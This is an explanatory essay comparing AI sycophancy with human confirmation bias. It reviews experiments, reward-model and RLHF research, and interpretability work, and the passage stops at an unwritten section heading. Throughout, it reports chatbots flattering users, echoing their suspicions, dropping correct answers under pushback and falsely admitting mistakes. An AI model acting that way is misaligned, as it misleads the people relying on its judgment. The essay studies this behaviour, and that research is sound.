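# Is AI flattery a distinct problem, or confirmation bias through a new interface?

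## The two accounts and what divides them

AI sycophancy, commonly called AI flattery, is a chatbot's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave someone surer of an opinion than the evidence warrants. People need to learn better habits if the harm comes from how they ask questions and read the replies, but developers need to change the models if it comes from the replies themselves.

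In an invented example, an office worker suspects that a colleague is taking credit for her work. She tells a chatbot that he presented their joint project to the director without mentioning her, and asks whether he is trying to push her out. The chatbot answers that her concern makes sense, that leaving out a collaborator's name is a common sign of credit-taking, and that she was perceptive to notice it. It does not mention that the director may have cut the meeting short. She goes to work the next day convinced that her suspicion was right.

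Someone who blames confirmation bias would point to her side of the conversation. She had almost made up her mind before she typed. She reported the one incident that fit her suspicion and left out the time he praised her to the whole team. She worded the question to make yes the easy answer, and she would probably have skimmed past a caution. She would have gone to work in the same mood after an ordinary web search for signs of a credit-stealing coworker.

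Someone who thinks the chatbot did harm of its own would point to the reply. Even if she really was unsure and asked in order to find out, the answer followed her guess and had nothing to do with the colleague's conduct. If she had asked whether he had simply forgotten, she might well have got a yes to that too. She mistook her own guess, repeated back to her, for a second opinion.

On a middle view, her loaded question gets an agreeable reply, the reply makes her next question more loaded, and ten messages later she is more certain than either her suspicion or the chatbot's agreeableness alone would have made her. All three views fit the same transcript, so rereading it will not settle which is right.

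### What the two terms cover

Confirmation bias has three parts: search (the questions a person asks and the sources they open), interpretation (how they weigh what they find), and memory (what they later recall). In *Confirmation bias in search*, the psychologist Tom Stafford would reserve the term for search and call the dismissal of contrary evidence "biased assimilation", though he admits this usage probably won't catch on. His distinction is useful even to those who keep the broad sense, because a chatbot takes over much of the search. Its reply determines which considerations come up, while interpretation and memory stay with the user.

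Liking to hear agreement is different from confirmation bias, though writers often conflate the two. Mountain View Voice's *That's a great point* (2026), a local news report on sycophancy research, uses "confirmation bias" to mean people's preference for supportive and validating interactions. That preference may bring someone back to an agreeable source, but it is not a way of handling evidence. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), on AI research tools, discusses AI-mediated confirmation bias alongside things the software does, such as ranking first the sources that support the starting hypothesis. If the term covers all of this, the claim that AI flattery is just confirmation bias becomes true by definition.

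The meaning of "sycophancy" has also broadened. Early studies looked at models that agreed with a false statement or gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's conduct, character or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what the user said.

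*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts sycophantic behaviours by whether the model favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. The office worker's chatbot could have flattered her in any of the four resulting ways.

| | Her position | Her as a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Tells her outright that he is taking credit | Praises her for being so perceptive |
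| **Implicit** | Lists the signs of credit-taking and omits innocent explanations | Passes over her own part in the quarrel to spare her feelings |

Of the 70 papers, 44 cover open agreement with a checkable error, and only one covers implicit deference to the user's abilities or character.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because the respondents had chosen to work on sycophancy or something close to it, and 47 of them had written papers in the review. They disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Agreement between individual experts' ratings was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings were very stable when averaged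 over the whole group, so the field does share a rough ranking, with abandoning a correct answer under pushback at the top, but individual researchers differ on where sycophancy begins.

Much of the difficulty concerns how the model treats the person. Experts rated agreement with a user's position about equally sycophantic whether the model expressed it openly (1.13 on average) or through framing and omission (1.20). They rated open flattery of the person similarly (1.15), but rated implicit flattery, such as a deferential tone or softened feedback, close to neutral (0.14).

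Studies of sycophancy may not all measure the same thing. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute facts, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice. Some sycophantic behaviours also resemble confirmation bias much more closely than others. A chatbot that lists only the incriminating signs leaves the office worker with the same one-sided evidence she might have gathered herself. Praise for her perceptiveness has no such counterpart, because search results don't compliment the person searching. Evidence that one of these behaviours does harm of its own would not show that the other does.

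### Who holds which account

According to the confirmation-bias account, the harm comes from users' own one-sided asking and reading, and the chatbot is a new channel for it. No scholar appears to have defended this account in full. Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025) come nearest in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*. They name three "pressure points", all of them things that users do: phrasing a query to reflect a belief, preferring content that fits the belief, and resisting content that does not. But they also blame the way chatbots tailor themselves to each user, and their own illustration counts against the full confirmation-bias account. They scripted a fearful patient attracted to "quantum therapy" and used the script with the standard ChatGPT and with a version they had set up to be friendlier and more engaging. The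 standard version mentioned the lack of scientific validation, while the friendlier one echoed the patient's enthusiasm. One scripted conversation with each version shows only that this can happen, but the replies differed even though the patient's side of the conversation was nearly the same.

In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, Mike Caulfield regards chatbots as "fancy search" and asks whether apparent flattery is sometimes just the tool working from the premise of a query, as any information tool must. A system that never took its users at their word would be useless. Caulfield once described to a model a scene from *Romancing the Stone* that was playing on his television, and the model replied that he had probably misremembered it. He doubts the label more than the harm, and grants that sycophancy can be "profoundly damaging" in the wrong situation.

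Psychological research gives considerable support to the confirmation bias account. People tend to test a hunch by looking for cases that would fit it, even when no one is flattering them. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examines the result in online search, where someone worried about caffeine looks up its health risks instead of its health effects and finds pages about risks. Chatbots' agreeableness also has a human origin. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters favour information that supports what they already believe, so training can reward agreement. A defender of the account could then argue that chatbots' flattery is human confirmation bias acting indirectly, through training.

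That last step proves less than it seems to. The raters' bias may explain why the model agrees, but the account is about the office worker's bias, and she is not one of the raters. The account depends on its prediction that an agreeable chatbot will do little harm to a user with no leaning, and that a user with a strong leaning will fare about as badly with a neutral tool.

The separate-harm account holds that the model's agreement does harm that the user's own bias does not explain. People who hold this view can still accept that confirmation bias exists. Cheng and colleagues, who ran experiments on advice about personal conflicts, want regulators to recognise sycophancy as "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm". This commits them to less than it seems to, because the phrase comes from a policy discussion about who should answer for the damage, and they themselves cite people's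 liking for confirmation to explain why users prefer flattering models.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a stronger claim in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. The mechanism they describe "requires no confirmation bias or motivated reasoning on the user's part", and it works even on a Bayesian reasoner, an idealised person who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose the office worker is such a person and thinks it equally likely that her colleague is or is not taking credit. She asks a witness who, she believes, would say yes four times in five if he were and one time in five if he were not. Given that belief, a yes should raise her estimate from 50% to 80%, and a no should lower it to 20%. But if the witness says yes to whatever anyone suggests, the yes is no evidence and her 80% is a mistake. She favoured neither answer and calculated correctly,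 but she was wrong about the witness. This could be called gullibility, which is a different failing from confirmation bias.

The mechanism can also work without false statements. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes modelling work at MIT in which a chatbot restricted to true facts still misleads its user by choosing facts that agree with the user's view.

The amplifier account is the middle view, that a user's confirmation bias and a chatbot's flattery together do more than the sum of their separate effects. If a user's slanted questions alone would raise her confidence by five points, and an agreeable chatbot alone would raise an unbiased user's by five, then slanted questions to an agreeable chatbot should raise confidence by more than ten. Dohnány and colleagues, a group that includes psychiatrists, state this view most clearly, calling the process "bidirectional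 belief amplification" and writing of risks that "neither humans nor chatbots would generate alone". The chatbot validates a belief, the user holds it more firmly and says so, and the chatbot's next reply draws on what she said.

To illustrate the loop, they ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with varying levels of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Each copy's paranoia increased the other's. No human took part, so this is evidence about how chatbots adapt, not how people do. It also shows only mutual influence, which is not quite the same as an effect greater than the sum of its parts.

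Many people who say "both" mean only that each cause contributes, not that one amplifies the other. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* considers whether delusions linked to chatbots are a new phenomenon or a new outlet for existing tendencies. In it, the researcher Stevie Chancellor answers that "both can be true": AI can start the spiral, but it does not create the biological conditions for delusion.

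Choosing between the accounts takes experiments with a control group, whose participants go through the same procedure without the thing being tested. For flattery, it is not obvious what that group should receive instead. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and takes no side, and two of its studies add a chatbot that challenges the user. Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral group, because participants often read "neutral" replies as tacit approval. Without a neutral group, a gap between affirmed and criticised users could come from the affirmation, the criticism or both. A no-chat control, in which participants decide without consulting an AI, instead shows whether the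 consultation left people worse off than they would have been on their own.

### Different from confirmation bias, or new with AI

Flattery can cause a harm that is distinct from confirmation bias but not new. A company director whose staff applaud every plan will make bad decisions even if she asks open questions and listens carefully to the answers, because all she hears is praise. Her own bias does not explain that harm. So proof that chatbots mislead unbiased users would show that AI flattery differs from confirmation bias, but would leave open whether it differs from human flattery.

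Motive may be a real difference between human and AI flattery. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe human sycophancy as intentional manoeuvring for personal or professional advantage, while most researchers now treat AI sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assume no intent behind it. How this difference affects the person flattered is less obvious, but it could matter indirectly, since people know to discount praise from someone who wants a promotion. The ethicist Cody Turner says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that users subconsciously see a computer as more objective than a human, which may give its flattery more weight.

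Chatbots are also easier to push into agreement than people. Dohnány and colleagues observe that they reverse their positions too readily when challenged, and that a dissatisfied user can give new instructions or start a fresh conversation, which nobody can do with a colleague. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models also affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. However, the same researchers found no significant difference in how far a flattering reply swayed people's judgment of a conflict, whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. This suggests that a single flattering reply has much the same effect whoever seems to have sent it, and that what is new is more likely to be how often people receive one and how easily they can get another.

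That kind of novelty is also compatible with the confirmation-bias account, since a private adviser available at any hour could make an old bias far more harmful without adding a new kind of harm.

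## What the user contributes: finding agreement without a flatterer

A person can become more confident in a wrong idea while getting only honest answers. The psychologist Peter Wason showed how in 1960 with a number game. He told participants that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing their own triples. After each one, he said whether it fitted.

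Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is even numbers going up by two. She proposes 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104, and Wason says yes each time. She then announces her rule, but it is wrong, because his rule was any three numbers in increasing order. If she had proposed 1-2-3, which breaks her rule, he would still have said yes, and she would have learned that her rule was wrong. Batista and Griffiths report that Wason's participants overwhelmingly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. In their own 2026 version of the game, a chatbot supplies the triples.

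One participant in Wason's experiment guessed that the rule was even numbers going up by two, and she tested three triples that fit her guess. The actual rule was any increasing numbers, so Wason had to say yes each time, without any flattery. She counted his answers as support, although she would have got them whether her guess was right or too narrow.

### Asking the question

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called this habit of testing a hunch on cases that fit it a "positive test strategy", and argued that it is often a good way to learn, especially about rare things. Suppose one mushroom in a hundred is poisonous, and a forager suspects the ones with red caps. If her hunch is wrong, a test on a red one will very probably show that it is harmless, and she will discover her mistake at once. Testing a brown one would teach her very little, because it will almost certainly be harmless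 whether she is right or wrong.

The office worker who suspects her colleague of taking credit looks for other occasions when he left out her name. If people in her office rarely do that innocently, her search is a fair test and might well find nothing. If they do it all the time because meetings are short, she will find omissions whatever his motives are. The same search leads her astray only in the second case, when she treats omissions she would have found anyway as evidence against him.

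Leung and Urminsky tested for the habit in online search, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, crime and bitcoin and wrote a Google search term to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. The share of one-sided terms ran from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The terms leaned weakly towards what people already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation rose to 0.34 when another 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

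Most people wrote fairly even-handed searches, and few of the rest were looking for agreement. But a slanted term still affects the beliefs of people who use it. Leung and Urminsky had 1,658 people search Google using one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", assigned at random. The two groups should therefore have started with similar beliefs on average, but after searching, their beliefs differed in the direction of their terms on all six topics. The difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

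To test whether the wording of a search alone could influence beliefs, the researchers showed another 251 people the same balanced results under three different caffeine searches. Their beliefs did not differ by search, which suggests that the earlier effect came from the results rather than the wording. The effect could also extend to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

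Leung and Urminsky call this the narrow search effect, and it is the closest case of confirmation bias working through a machine that does not flatter. The effect does not depend on Google inferring what the person hopes to find. A similar effect appeared when the researchers showed 774 people a ready-made ChatGPT reply to one of the slanted queries. Beliefs diverged by about half a standard deviation on three of four topics, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

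Leung and Urminsky attribute the effect to the combination of slanted search terms and search algorithms that prioritize relevance over breadth. Anyone who attributes the whole effect to the user has to treat a narrow answer to a narrow question as the neutral baseline.

### How one-sided real questions are

Researchers often choose the topics that people search in experiments, so records of real conversations are a useful check. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 health conversations with chatbots. They counted a question as leading if, for example, the user asked whether a particular drug would work for a condition instead of asking which drug would be best. About 23% of messages seeking a treatment recommendation were leading, and about 33% of conversations seeking one contained a leading message.

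The correct answer to a leading question is often yes. Two clinicians read 75 of these messages. Both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18, and neither objected in just over half. A chatbot that agreed with the user when neither clinician objected might have been right, so a count of leading questions overstates how often users steer themselves towards a bad answer.

Political conversations look even less one-sided, at least when judged by the user's purpose. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) drew on 4.3 million conversations and sorted nearly 249,000 political messages by what the user wanted. Users sought information or an explanation in 64.7% of them and voiced an opinion or argument in 9.4%. These figures are good evidence against the idea that people mostly bring their politics to a chatbot for approval. They provide little evidence about slant, however,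 because someone who asks why nuclear energy is dangerous is also asking for information.

Personal advice is different, since the user is usually the only witness. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what to do in their own lives. Users pushed back against Claude's replies in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic also describes users supplying a lot of one-sided detail, but does not say how often. Some of this one-sidedness is unavoidable. The office worker is not biased for leaving out what the director said before she joined the meeting, because she wasn't there to hear it.

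Chatting may itself make people ask more slanted questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as student loan forgiveness, for a short essay. Participants used either web search or a neutral chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. On average, the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15 with the plain chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave sources.

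The extra slant did not make the essays more one-sided, and participants' own ratings of their views hardly changed. But when they later read one article on each side, the chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web searchers. Each group had about 40 people, most of whom made only three or four queries, so these effect sizes are rough. The result still makes it hard to divide the blame cleanly between user and chatbot, because the slant was the users' own but they showed more of it when using a chatbot. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot set to reinforce users' opinions made their queries even more slanted.

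This does not mean that people look for a flatterer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that participants neither preferred a more sycophantic chatbot nor sought AI advice more often on the tasks where the advice pushed them further towards their initial leaning.

### Reading the answer and remembering it

People's existing views can bias how they judge even a fair answer. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, one study that found it deterred murder and one that found it did not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better research. Each side also reported holding a more extreme view afterwards, so reading the same evidence had apparently driven them further apart.

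The finding about how people judged the studies is better supported than the finding that they grew more extreme. Lord and his colleagues asked participants to describe how their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three survey experiments to test whether contrary evidence hardens people's opinions, and found no sign that it does.

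Leung and Urminsky also found readers more open than the 1979 result suggests. They had 770 people search for how thinking abilities change with age, and secretly gave some of them a mixture of favourable and unfavourable results instead of results for their own search term. Those who saw the mixture ended up 0.6 points more positive about ageing. A chatbot version with 793 people produced nearly the same difference between broad and narrow answers. In both studies, participants found the broader material just as useful and relevant. If they had been screening out whatever did not suit them, the broader material should have made little difference to their views.

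Many people can be persuaded about ageing and caffeine, and Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects where opinions are politically charged. People's prior beliefs also persisted after a broader search. In a study of 751 people searching for caffeine's health effects, two people who started one point apart in their beliefs ended, on average, 0.64 points apart if they used their own search terms and 0.55 points apart if everyone had to use the same balanced term. Slanted wording therefore explains only a small part of why beliefs persisted. Biased reading may explain some of the rest, but so may good sense, since one page of search results should not overturn everything a person already knows about caffeine.

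Memory is the last step. In a 1978 experiment, Mark Snyder and Seymour Uranowitz had students read a woman's life story, then told some of them that she was a lesbian and others that she was heterosexual. When the students later answered factual questions about the story, their answers leaned towards the description they had heard. A user could similarly remember the part of a chatbot's reply about credit-taking and forget the caution. The search experiments by Leung and Urminsky and by Sharma and colleagues do not show whether this happens, because participants answered questions soon after they finished searching.

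### Why add a new category?

The best argument for the confirmation-bias account comes from general psychology. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, take 17 biases that psychologists have mostly studied separately and propose that each could come from one of six basic beliefs, combined with a general tendency to process information in line with one's beliefs. For example, someone who believes "I make correct assessments of the world" will tend to think that bias is mainly other people's problem (the bias blind spot) and to see news coverage as slanted against their side (the hostile media bias). That belief and the general tendency may be enough to produce both biases.

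People can show confirmation bias without wanting a particular answer. Oeberst and Imhoff cite studies, including Wason's number game, in which people favoured a hypothesis they had no stake in. They conclude that researchers should ask whether each supposedly separate bias goes beyond confirmation bias.

That standard is demanding when applied to AI flattery. The office worker already thinks she is a good judge of people, so she accepts the compliment when the chatbot calls her perceptive. Nobody proposes a special category of harm for horoscopes, though one might have had the same effect on her.

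The argument can also be tested. Deliberately looking for reasons against one's own view reduces several known biases, and Oeberst and Imhoff expect it to work on all the biases they list. If flattery merely reinforces the same habit, doing this should protect people from an agreeable chatbot about as well as it protects them from a narrow search. It partly protects against narrow search. When Leung and Urminsky asked some participants to consider, before searching, how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs, the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87.

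Parsimony only favours the simpler of two explanations if both cover the same facts, and here they may not. Oeberst and Imhoff explain how people find and use information, but not why a chatbot's answer leans towards the person who asked. Their principle is also hard to disprove, since they allow that people may ignore, underweight, discredit or reframe unwelcome evidence, and almost any stubborn belief fits one of those descriptions. A clearer test case would be someone who does none of these things and is misled anyway.

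### Where the comparison with search breaks down

A search engine selects from pages that already exist, whereas a chatbot writes its answer on demand. Batista and Griffiths regard this as a difference in kind. If the office worker searches for signs that a coworker is stealing credit, she gets articles written for anyone with that worry. None of them mentions her colleague or the meeting with the director, so she has to make the connection herself. If she asks a chatbot, it writes a new answer that makes the connection for her.

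A chatbot can also infer her leaning from the story she told first, even if she ends by asking neutrally what he might have been thinking. How firmly a user states something matters too. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models that work through a problem before answering, using questions with false assumptions built in. The models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of those assumptions, and their performance still depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption.

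This flexibility can also work against the user's bias. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned the query "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did not do this reliably, and they found the narrow search effect again when people used it to look up caffeine. But the same slanted question can evidently get a balanced or an agreeable answer depending on how a company built its system, and the user's bias cannot explain which one she gets.

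## What the model contributes: how a chatbot comes to agree

Developers make a chatbot in three stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Last, they tune it on people's judgments of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers have mostly looked for the source of sycophancy in this last stage, because the people who judge the answers may prefer ones that agree with them.

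### From raters to replies

Tuning on human feedback has three steps. Raters read a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer by predicting how raters would judge it. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before.

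*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training can amplify a slight preference among raters. In the most common version of RLHF, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first over the second. Tuning then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

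Suppose that in half of its replies, the untuned chatbot tells the office worker that her colleague is taking credit, and in the other half it offers innocent explanations. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 1, the tuned chatbot agrees in 60% of its replies. With β at 5, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, and it agrees in 88%, even though the raters' preference is just as mild. If the untuned chatbot had agreed in only 1% of its replies, the same tuning would have raised that to about 7%, so tuning has the largest effect when the untuned replies are close to evenly split.

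Raters can prefer agreeable answers in most comparisons without producing this outcome. If they favoured those answers only slightly but overwhelmingly rejected a few terrible ones, the scores could still favour correction on average. Finding out whether raters' choices reward agreement in practice therefore requires data.

The first substantial evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, a team based mainly at Anthropic (a different Sharma ran the search experiment). They took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 qualities such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated which qualities predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single quality changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six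 percentage points, and the raters rewarded truthfulness too.

The team also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 by having it score answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the flattery was unusually persuasive.

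Newer reward models still have the fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions that each one got right when no user had suggested an answer. When a user suggested a wrong answer, they favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. The researchers tried to remove the fault by deleting the part of the reward model's internal signal that tracked agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing something useful, such as agreement with right ones.

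Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia wrote prompts in which the user was mistaken, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Human feedback therefore favours the truth on most prompts, at least for factual questions, but favours agreeing with the user's mistake on a large minority.

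Some of the behaviour appears before models are trained on ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of freely available models, saved at different stages of training. Every base model shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt claimed was right, and shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. But when the user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept it, while every version with further training dropped it more often than its base model did. In one family of models, this tendency was worst straight after training on example conversations, and tuning on preferences then reduced it.

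These were mostly small models answering multiple-choice questions, and they may not behave like the chatbots people use. Still, the results suggest that raters are not the only cause of the agreement. A model trained only to predict text has already learned to use a claim in the prompt as a clue to what comes next.

### Asking the same question twice

To separate the model's contribution from the user's, researchers put the same question to a model with and without a stated opinion and compare the answers. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 6 when asked what 18 − 12 is, but answers 5 when the user first says they believe the answer is 5. The model can evidently do the subtraction, so the user's opinion must have changed its answer. In another version, the user correctly says that the answer is 6. The model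 should agree here, and a test that counted this as flattery would reward models for disagreeing with users who are right.

If a model gets 100 sums right when nobody offers an opinion, but switches to the user's wrong answer on 20 of them, its sycophancy rate is 20%. The user's reading habits cannot affect this rate, because no user reads the answers.

Sharma and colleagues ran this comparison on five chatbots in 2023. When a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the researchers instead questioned answers the models had already given, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

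More recent models vary widely in how often they adopt a user's answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. When the user suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so adopting one was not always a mistake. But the two models come from the same company and received the same kinds of suggestions, so nothing about users could explain a gap that large.

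How often a model shows one kind of sycophancy is a poor guide to how often it shows another. OpenAI reported making changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the test based on personal advice.

Even for a single behaviour, a low rate of changed answers can mislead. Yao and colleagues observe that a model may keep its answer because it gives the user's opinion little weight, or because it was already very sure of the answer. Training after the base stage made their models surer, increasing the first choice's lead over the second to between two and twenty times its earlier size. The trained models often changed their answers less than their base models did while giving the user's opinion at least as much weight. If that holds for larger models, a chatbot that keeps its answers on arithmetic could still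 change them on a question like the office worker's, where no answer is far ahead of the others.

### How much should an opinion count?

The arithmetic test works because a user's belief about 18 − 12 gives the model no useful information. The office worker's belief about her colleague does, because she knows him and the model does not, so a sensible adviser would move some way towards her view. But it is hard to say how far is too far when nobody knows the right answer.

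Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare the model with its own stated probabilities. They ask the model how likely a claim is, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule uses these three figures to give the probability the model should state after learning of the evidence. For example, a model might put the chance that the colleague takes credit at 30%, and the chance that he would omit her name at 60% if he takes credit and 20% if he does not. Once it learns that he omitted her name, its estimate should be 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%.

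The researchers then ask the model for that estimate in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named outsider who believes the claim, and with the user as the believer. Suppose the answers are 56%, 60% and 75%. The first measure of sycophancy is the rise from 60% to 75%, which occurs only because the believer is the user. The second is how much further the opinion moves the estimate from the 56% that the model's own figures imply.

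Atwell and colleagues tested models on forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgments, and questions about what is acceptable in different cultures. All six models in their main comparison shifted their estimates further toward a view when it came from the user than when it came from an outsider. From a starting estimate of 50%, the extra shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o mini to about 52%, and the smallest Llama model to about 76%. The Llama figure is fragile, since it falls to 59% if the researchers ask for each estimate five times instead of once.

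The user's opinion did not always make the estimates less consistent. Some models had adjusted their estimates too little for the evidence, and shifting towards the user's opinion happened to bring them closer to the Bayesian figure. The method also assumes that the user and the outsider are equally well informed. This assumption is reasonable for the tasks Atwell and colleagues chose, but it would overstate the sycophancy of a chatbot that gave more weight to the office worker's view of her own office than to a stranger's.

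Shapira, Cheng and Orgad go further and doubt that agreement on factual questions is mainly a bid for approval. They gave models the same wrong answer, attributing it to the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source. The user had somewhat more influence than the third party, but a credible source had far more than either. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference.

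They conclude that models give too much weight to claims in general, including the user's. Opus 5 fits this explanation because it seldom gave way to users and also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. If they are right, a chatbot that endorses a false claim is more like a gullible colleague than a yes-man. That would distinguish it from human flattery, though the user gets her own guess back either way. The experiment does not cover praise, which is harder to explain as excessive trust in what the user said.

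### Praise and agreement inside the model

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for the difference between praise and agreement inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over examples in which the answer praised the user, then subtracted the average for examples without praise. The result is a direction that represents praise. They used the same method to find directions for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones.

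Adding the praise direction while the model was writing made it praise users more but hardly changed how often it agreed with them. Adding the direction for false agreement made it endorse more wrong claims, with little effect on praise or on agreement with true claims. The model represented the two kinds of agreement almost identically in its early layers and separately in later ones. The pattern held in several models.

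Praise resembles confirmation bias much less than one-sided agreement does, so researchers studying a "sycophantic chatbot" need to specify which of the two they found. There may be more than two types. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed types of sycophancy that were hard to tell apart from the text alone, and could separate them perfectly using the model's internal numbers.

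### Memory and long conversations

Most of these tests use a single question from a stranger, but real users return to the same chatbot, which may keep their past conversations or a summary of them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges use a study chatbot for two weeks, and they sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models answered with and without a student's history, and another model judged whether each answer found any fault with the person asking.

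Memory profiles, short summaries of what a chatbot has learned about a user, generally had the largest effect. They increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The dilemmas stayed the same, so more slanted wording did not cause the increase. Some of the increase may not have come from the students, because artificial conversations unrelated to them also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini.

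On political topics, the students rated how far an explanation reflected their views. The history affected those ratings only when the model could infer their views from it. This is one way the amplifier account could be right, because a suspicion the office worker voiced last week could slant the answer to an even-handed question today. But this is not inevitable, since neither the conversations nor the memory profiles significantly changed how often GPT-5.1 agreed.

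### The GPT-4o update

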